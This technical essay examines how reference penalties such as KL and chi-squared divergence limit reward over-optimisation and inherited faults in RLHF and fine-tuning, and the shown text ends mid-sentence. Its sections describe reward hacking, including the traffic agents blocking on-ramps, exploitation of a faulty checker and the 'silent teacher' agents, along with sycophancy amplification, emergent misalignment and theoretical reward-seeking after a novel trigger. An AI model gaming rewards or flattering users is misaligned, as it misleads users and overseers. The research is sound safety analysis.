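The guarantee they derive uses a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

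$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Moving from the reference to a policy π can shift the average of that error by at most √χ², by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Subtracting the worst case gives

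$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each Δ is a gain over the reference. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 1.2 standard deviations. If χ² is 2.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the bound is zero and promises only that the policy is no worse than the reference.

Chi-squared divergence works here because it averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy at t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² is about 100,000. Any policy that gained 15 points from those errors would need a χ² of at least 300. The protection fails if the errors have infinite variance.

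Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, similarly show that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent DPO from over-optimising on a fixed set of comparisons, and that a one-line change based on χ² gives a provable guarantee. However, changing the divergence does not remove the reference's defaults. With a χ² penalty on whole responses, the optimal policy still keeps the reference's odds between two responses with equal rewards, unless those rewards are so low that it gives both zero probability.

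### Close in actions, far apart in results

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a policy acting over many steps can stay close to the reference under the usual penalty and still end up in very different situations. The penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, and small differences in those probabilities accumulate.

One example is a simulated insulin controller. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less of it each time. Its doses look much like the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If each dose varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, lowering the average by 0.1 units adds only 0.005 nats of KL divergence from the reference per dose. If the shortfalls added up, the total after 1,000 doses would be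 100 units too low, about three times the total's standard deviation.

The remedy is to compare the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. There is no simple formula for the divergence between these measures, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it using a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They tested penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

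| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. Penalties on actions prevented such severe failures in every simulation, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations they did not really improve on the reference, whereas penalties on the occupancy measure did. Choosing χ² or KL mattered less than choosing whether to compare actions or occupancy measures,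 and the best score in the pandemic simulation, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations alone.

These scores overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. The chatbot results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, although they make the KL penalty look more effective. The unpenalised chatbot was trained long past its peak, and stopping it early might have worked as well as the penalty.

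For a chatbot that answers once, the response is the only action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. The only remaining comparison is between χ² and KL, and their difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The two kinds of penalty do differ for agents that use tools over many turns. A per-token penalty could leave such an agent's wording nearly unchanged while the files or accounts it works on end up in a state very different from anything the reference would have produced.

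### When the reference already exploits the reward

Staying close to the reference can't remove a fault the reference already has. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. A faulty checker accepted the correct product and also one particular wrong answer on each of 64 problems. Both answers earned a reward of 1, so the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference's odds between them. About 13% of the reference's accepted answers were wrong, and at the optimum that share stays the same for any penalty weight β.

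Training without a penalty could do better or worse. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems discouraged the same answer and the network uses the same parameters for all of them. A penalty of β = 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, nothing discouraged it, and the share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. The penalty therefore helps only if the reference exploits the checker less than unpenalised training would. The experiment used two-digit answers and a network of about 100,000 parameters, so its numbers are weak evidence about large models, but the result for the optimum holds at any size.

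### What a KL budget can promise

A limit on KL divergence restricts how common tuning can make a rare kind of response. If a kind of response has probability p under the reference, a policy that always gives it must diverge from the reference by at least −log p nats. A limit of 1 nat therefore prevents a kind of response from becoming universal if it makes up fewer than 37% of the reference's answers. A limit of 10 nats, which is within the range Gao and colleagues explored, allows this for a kind that appears once in 22,000 answers. The limit also applies to the average over prompts, so a policy with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could diverge by 10 nats on 1% of prompts and match the reference on the rest.

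The guarantee from correlated proxies depends on the choice of reference. It assumes that the correlation and the distance are both measured relative to the same policy, which is another reason to use the model whose responses people compared. With any other reference, a developer may have an accurate reward model and a small divergence and still have no guarantee. The reference should also rarely produce the responses that the reward model overrates. A base model probably gives strange outputs more probability than an SFT model does, so the same limit on divergence would exclude fewer of them.

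New preference comparisons can justify moving the reference. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula from Gao and colleagues predicts a final gold score b·d·log k higher than a single round would give, provided that the constants stay the same and distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the SFT model gave better policies but left them less room to improve.

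## Faults and safeguards inherited from the reference

A reference model has both faults and safeguards. For example, it may go along with some of its users' mistakes and refuse most dangerous requests. Penalising distance from the reference is a crude way to control faults or preserve safeguards, because a fault can become much more common with very little KL divergence, and a penalty strong enough to protect a safeguard can also block useful learning.

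### When tuning makes a fault more common

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. A model that agrees is being sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a false belief because the user holds it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when preference tuning makes a trait like this more common. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so the formulas below are converted.)

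Let g(y) be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if not. Under the best policy, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), the average of g is the reference's average of g·exp(r/β) divided by Z, which is the reference's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference's own average of g leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

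Tuning therefore makes a trait more common exactly when the reference's responses with the trait have a higher average exp(r/β) than its responses without it.

Now split the responses into two groups. Let p be the share of the reference's answers that agree with the user, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the answers that correct the user. The change in the share of agreeing answers is

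$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the results are:

| Agreement in the reference | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 29% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the shift vanishes when the reference almost always or almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. They conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. That holds at β = 1, where a 1% rate of agreement becomes 1.6%. It fails badly at β = 0.1, because m₁ is then 148 times m₀ and p also appears in the shift's denominator. A low rate of agreement in the reference protects the tuned model only if the penalty is strong relative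 to the reward gap.

Weakening the penalty doesn't always increase the fault, however. Suppose the reference agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of the correcting answers score 0 and the best 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average score. Agreement rises to 55% at β = 2, but it falls to 48% at β = 1 and to 15% at β = 0.5, because the exponential gives more weight to the few excellent corrections as β falls. Average scores therefore determine whether agreement rises or falls only when the penalty is strong. If the rare high scores belonged to agreeing answers, a weak penalty would have the opposite effect.

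### How often reward models favour agreement

If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits people's preferences exactly, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% lose 99% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

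Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, score agreement with the user above accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for the smaller and larger reward models.

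The figure is a rough estimate. The two instructions produce different styles, and the experiment didn't control for length or enthusiasm, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Some prompts don't contain a false belief, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. Because the 64-64 split was forced, the figure shows which kind of answer the reward model prefers, but not how often a real reference would produce each kind.

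In a second test, the researchers applied best-of-n sampling to an SFT model to see whether the gap predicts behaviour. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result is more convincing because the gap had been measured on responses from a different model. A public checkpoint tuned from the same SFT model with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

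Raters may prefer answers that confirm a mistake because they find agreement kinder, or because they share the misconception. If they share it, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### The reference as a ceiling

Their proposed remedy keeps the usual optimum as far as possible but forbids any increase in sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference does, it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary tuned policy. They prove that this policy is unique, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer:

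$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the table's example, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward gap, so a reference that agrees 20% of the time yields a tuned model that also agrees 20% of the time. The rest of the tuning is unaffected. For example, a clear correction still gains probability relative to a muddled one, by as much as it would with λ at zero. When tuning alone would reduce agreement, λ is zero and has no effect.

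The rule would also stop the drift that comes from resetting the reference. In the earlier example, ten resets raised the rate of agreement with mistaken claims from 10% to 94%. Applied in every round, the rule would keep that rate from rising above 10%, and any round that lowered the rate would lower the limit for the next.

The reference's rate may not be acceptable, because it comes from the reference's training data and nobody chose it as the right rate for an assistant to confirm mistakes. Two developers could both follow the rule with references that agree with users' mistakes 5% and 40% of the time, and the second developer's model would pass despite being badly sycophantic. The best defence of the rule is that it only requires the tuning step not to make anything worse, which people can accept without first agreeing on the right rate.

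The mathematics doesn't need the reference's level either. To hold agreement at a chosen rate t below p, the deduction becomes

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0} + \beta \log \frac{p/(1-p)}{t/(1-t)},$$

provided that this is positive. In the example at β = 1, bringing agreement down from a reference level of 20% to 2% takes a deduction of about 3.0 instead of 0.5. A developer who knows that the reference has a fault, and can detect it well enough to stop it growing, can usually detect it well enough to aim lower.

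The deduction is hard to use in practice because it applies only to prompts with a false belief, so someone or something has to know which beliefs are false. It also needs a classifier for agreement, and a model trained against that classifier may learn to agree in ways it misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single λ because a separate one for every prompt would be impractical, but this limits only the average, so sycophancy could still rise on some topics while falling on others. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their own correction or measured how much of the benefit of tuning it would keep.

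### Protecting a safe model during narrow training

The opposite problem arises when the reference behaves well and later training could spoil that behavior. Researchers discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They call this *emergent misalignment*. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has good reason to worry, because the training data may look harmless.

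Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five safeguards that such a company could apply during training:

- a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the fine-tuning examples
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations
- "persona vectors", which add an internal direction associated with evil behaviour during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves
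- "inoculation", a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training only
- ordinary, harmless instruction data mixed into the training set

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 examples in each set. GPT-4o-mini then judged the model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. A good safeguard should keep the general answers safe and still let the model learn the narrow task, even though the task here is to give bad answers. These are averages over the four datasets:

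| Safeguard | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% harmless data, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
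| 5% harmless data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed about 92% of the broad misalignment and kept answers more coherent than any other method, even though it compared the two models only on the narrow training examples. The same parameters produce the answers to both narrow and general questions, so limiting the change on one also limited it on the other. However, the model learned only about half as much of the narrow task.

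How steep this price is depends on β and on the data:

| β | Code: general | Code: domain | Medical: general | Medical: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

On code, a penalty of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment with almost no downside, so the chosen value of 0.1 makes the method look worse than necessary. On medical advice, no value achieved both aims. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to ease the same trade-off by letting the penalty decay during training. It addresses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

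### What the penalty stops a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. In one, they changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the changed versions. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

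The difference probably comes from how confident the reference is. The reference gives the usual answer to a sum nearly all of its probability, so the tuned model must diverge very far from it to give another answer often. An unfamiliar language is difficult for the model, but there it has no strongly favored wrong answer. If this explanation is right, a blanket penalty most hinders a developer who wants to change an established behavior, whether or not that behavior relates to safety.

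In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty. With a penalty of weight β, it reached 88% at β = 0.1 and 78% at 0.3, but fell to 61% at 1. Persona vectors reduced accuracy far more on this task, leaving it at 66% or 38% depending on their strength.

### Why harmless data worked better

Mixing in harmless data barely affected performance on the narrow task, because nothing in the loss opposed learning it. Kaczér and colleagues argue that training drifts toward a generally malicious character because such a character fits the harmful examples well. When the data also includes examples that this character would predict badly, drifting toward it raises the loss, but a model that misbehaves only in the narrow domain can still fit all the data.

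The researchers therefore chose the examples that a set of misaligned models, none trained on the domain under test, predicted much less accurately than the original model did. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered the refusals out. The selected data then beat a random sample on both safety and coherence.

One variant shows that the reference itself was not the problem. The researchers took general prompts, had the original model answer them, and mixed those answers into the training. Imitating samples from the original model is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from it, so this is also a reference penalty, but on general prompts and not on the task. Results for the 32-billion-parameter model allow a direct comparison:

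| Safeguard, 32B model | Medical: general | Medical: domain | Legal: general | Legal: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 64.3% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| KL penalty on the task, β = 0.1 | 2.5% | 37.7% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 20% extra data, answered by the original model | 2.3% | 62.0% | 0.2% | 25.3% |

With medical data, both methods gave nearly the same protection, but the model kept almost all of its performance on the narrow task when the pull toward the reference applied to prompts outside that task. Thinking Machines' repair of a chat model relied on the same choice of prompts. The evidence is limited because most of these scores come from single runs with one AI judge, and the researchers reused the 7B model's β for the larger one. The 32B model was also somewhat more misaligned on average with only 5% of selected data (4.5%) than with the KL penalty (2.8%).

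### Drift on ordinary tasks

Most fine-tuning uses correct examples and changes behaviour less dramatically. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average. GRPO with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.005) moved them by only 1.5, consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The runs also differed in learning rate, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

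For two of the models, the researchers added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

| β | Average change in score | Scores that clearly shifted, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 13 |

A stronger penalty kept behaviour closer to the original, including where the original was worse. Across all four models, fine-tuning without a penalty had improved 28 of 60 scores and worsened 30, and Elcock and colleagues note that the penalty reversed good changes along with bad ones. This count involves a value judgement, since the scoring treats a lower rate of accepting modification as better, although the paper defines corrigibility as the acceptance of correction. The table also doesn't match the models by how much they learned, so some of the stability may reflect less learning.

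Stopping training early is an easier safeguard. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. The average kept across all seven was 93%. When they trained on reckless medical advice, stopping early never preserved 90% of the task skill, because misalignment appeared while the model was still learning the task.

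Elcock and colleagues doubt that early stopping is enough, since much of the drift they saw had occurred by the time the model had learned its task. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result because the two studies used different baselines. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a twin trained on secure code, and counted a checkpoint as safe if the two didn't differ significantly, so any drift they shared would not appear. Elcock's team measured distance from the original model.

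### A blanket penalty or a limit on one trait

A KL penalty is a poor control for any particular trait, because the size of the divergence has little to do with how much people would mind the change. In the sycophancy example at β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 29% at a divergence of only 0.024 nats, while learning a new meaning for the plus sign requires a very large divergence.

A penalty can target a specific trait instead of keeping the whole model close to the reference. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a misaligned version of itself to find internal features that caused misalignment when amplified in the original model and reduced it when suppressed in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, it penalised those features only when they moved past their original level in the harmful direction. Across six domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by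 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%. The paper reports a better trade-off than with a KL penalty.

Like the no-amplification rule for sycophancy, the method uses the reference's level as a one-sided limit and leaves everything else free to change. The same rule can set a floor for a safeguard. A developer could require the tuned model to refuse dangerous requests at least as often as the reference does, and add just enough extra reward for refusals to ensure it. Using the reference's level is easier to justify here, provided the developer has tested the reference and found that level adequate.

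Limits on named traits cover only the traits someone has thought to name, and a model can still change in ways they miss during training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through features or layers that the penalty didn't cover. A KL penalty on the outputs avoids this problem on the prompts where it applies, because any change in the model's answers adds to the divergence, whichever features or layers produce it. A developer could combine a weak KL penalty on general prompts with strict limits on the few traits that matter most. The objective for sycophancy already has this form, with a KL term for general behaviour and a deduction for agreement, but no one has tried it in training yet.

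## Imitation models as references in unfamiliar situations

One way to limit an optimiser is to let it choose only among actions that a trusted person might take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, developed a version of this idea called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

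### What a quantilizer guarantees

Sampling from the best fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. If a person's choices cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 times, even if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

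The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows far more harm than the quantilizer does. Other policies within that limit can cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time, because KL divergence limits only the average log-ratio between a policy's probabilities and the trusted ones, while a quantilizer limits the ratio for every action.

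The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution rarely causing harm in the situation at hand. If 0.5% of the person's likely actions were disastrous, the upper bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 would be 50%. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. An agent that picks from the top 1% of actions at each of three steps can make a three-step plan a million times more likely, so a one-in-a-million plan can become certain. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

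Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified another condition. Suppose the true value of an action is its measured reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k over the demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected measured reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can be positive without limit, the guarantee disappears, because large positive values can offset large negative ones in the average. For example, the hidden part might be 1,000 for half of the demonstrations and −1,000 for the other half, which averages to zero, but the quantilizer might select only from the negative half.

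Carey tested the idea by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing pinball. The rewards were deliberately flawed. For example, the robot earned reward for leaning forward, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on hopping, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee should have applied. Carey points out that the networks learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the quantilizer, so their results could fall short of the guarantee.

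### A person and a model of that person

The same problem affects the KL penalty when the reference is a model that imitates people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tuned model can be close to such a reference and still far from the people it imitates. Imitation training makes KL(person‖model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(tuned‖model) small. The developer wants KL(tuned‖person) to be small, but it can still be large because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances ensures that two points near a third are near each other.

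A tuned policy can match a model that closely imitates a person and still have infinite KL divergence from that person. Suppose a person choosing between heads and tails always picks tails, while the model picks heads 1% of the time. KL(person‖model) is then about 0.01 nats. If the tuned policy is identical to the model, KL(tuned‖model) is zero, but KL(tuned‖person) is infinite because the tuned policy sometimes picks heads and the person never does.

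The gap is infinite only if the person never picks heads, but it can still be large if the person rarely does. If the person picks heads once in a trillion times and the tuned policy always does, the policy is 4.6 nats from the model but 27.6 nats from the person.

The gap doesn't arise when the trusted policy is itself a network, such as an earlier checkpoint, because the penalty can use that network's probabilities. A developer who needs a copy that takes less compute to run can also train the copy to keep the divergence from copy to original small. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how much data this takes when the learner has access to the teacher's action probabilities. People can't supply such probabilities for everything they might do, so a model of a person has to learn from what the person did.

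### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

In a familiar situation, a good model gives very little probability to things the person it imitates never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that in unfamiliar situations, even an ideal predictor has to give such behaviour more probability. Their predictor is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. It considers every computable hypothesis about what comes next and gives each a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

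Suppose this predictor has observed an office assistant for years, and a developer uses it as the reference for an agent that earns reward through a rating system. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the assistant. Write an altered copy that makes the same predictions until some simple event that has never happened before, such as the first message dated 2040. After that event, the copy predicts that the assistant will do whatever earns almost the highest possible reward.
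2. The altered copy needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for a plan. If this code takes Δ bits, the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the assistant changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the altered copies of all the hypotheses together have a weight of at least 2^−Δ. The predictor therefore gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a reward-seeking agent would give it.
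5. An agent that starts seeking reward at that point has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ log 2.

In symbols, where ξ is the predictor and π the agent's policy from the event onward,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d.$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, E is the event, and d is a constant for the planning code. The theorem as printed has a looser bound, Δ/log 2. The remaining term is the length of the number used to determine when the search stops, which is the agent's target value v multiplied by the probability ξ(h) of the history so far. That probability may be extremely small, but the search needs only a rough value. Even if the probability is 2^(−10^12), the exponent takes only about 40 bits.

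The assistant's real behaviour after the event doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem holds even if the assistant would never seek reward this way. The bound also covers everything the agent does for the rest of its life. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 693 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token over 10 million tokens. Before the event, the agent can imitate the predictor and use none of its KL budget. Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic reward and planner, so developers can't use the theorem to work out which limit would be safe.

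Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, which is based on differences between probabilities rather than their ratios, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted person. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

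### Why more data helps so slowly

More observations of the assistant improve the predictor in familiar situations, but they affect the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. For example, once messages dated 2040 have arrived, the altered copies need a different trigger, whose description might be longer.

Simple triggers run out extremely slowly. Suppose the predictor has seen a trillion steps. Step number 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, is still ahead, and describing it takes only the number 40, or between five and six bits, plus a fixed amount of code. After a million times as much data, step 2⁶⁰ is still ahead, and the number 60 takes about 0.6 bits more than 40, which raises this part of the bound by only about 0.4 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable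 function that tends to infinity. Their proof allows events extremely far in the future, but the powers of two show that growth is already tiny if the agent runs for about as many more steps as the predictor has already seen.

They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### The silent teacher

To see whether a real language model leaves similar room for simple behaviour, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat with a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference model. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive replies. The agent's reward was the sum of these scores over an episode of 256 tokens. The agent was a single trained layer that took Mixtral's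 internal activations as input and adjusted Mixtral's next-token probabilities.

The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token, but every weight they tried was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent never learned one. They instead designed the network so that its total divergence from Mixtral stayed within a budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of those four because it had learned much less than the others.

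The agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and it uses almost no tokens, so one episode can hold many of these half-point rewards if both sides stay silent. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the silence added little divergence. The agents with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. That change would have exceeded the 10-nat budget, and the agents with that budget kept up the silence less reliably.

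GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token halved. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who watches only the divergence per token could therefore think a longer conversation is closer to the reference when the model is behaving worse. Cohen and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of the total divergence.

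They also argue that the agents' behaviour diverged further from real people's than from Mixtral's. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 times into one that always occurs, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student in need of encouragement. This is plausible, but nobody counted, and the 10-nat agents were not always silent. The web also contains blank worksheets and script templates, so Mixtral may have learned the pattern from its data rather than assigning it some probability as a precaution.

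The experiment shows that with a modest KL budget, an agent can push a base model into a simple, repetitive pattern that the model then continues by itself. It doesn't test the theory's most alarming claim, that plans for near-maximal reward are simple enough for a predictor to give them non-negligible probability. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event, and its reward was easy to exploit. Most assistants are tuned with an SFT model as the reference and a reward model that would probably score an empty answer badly, so we can't infer from these results how often such failures occur in deployed systems.

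### A reference that asks for help

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose is a reference that gives an action little probability unless every plausible hypothesis about the person supports it. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do. Here is a case with three equally likely hypotheses and two actions:

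| | Action A | Action B | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Lower probabilities in the reference can only increase the divergence from it, so

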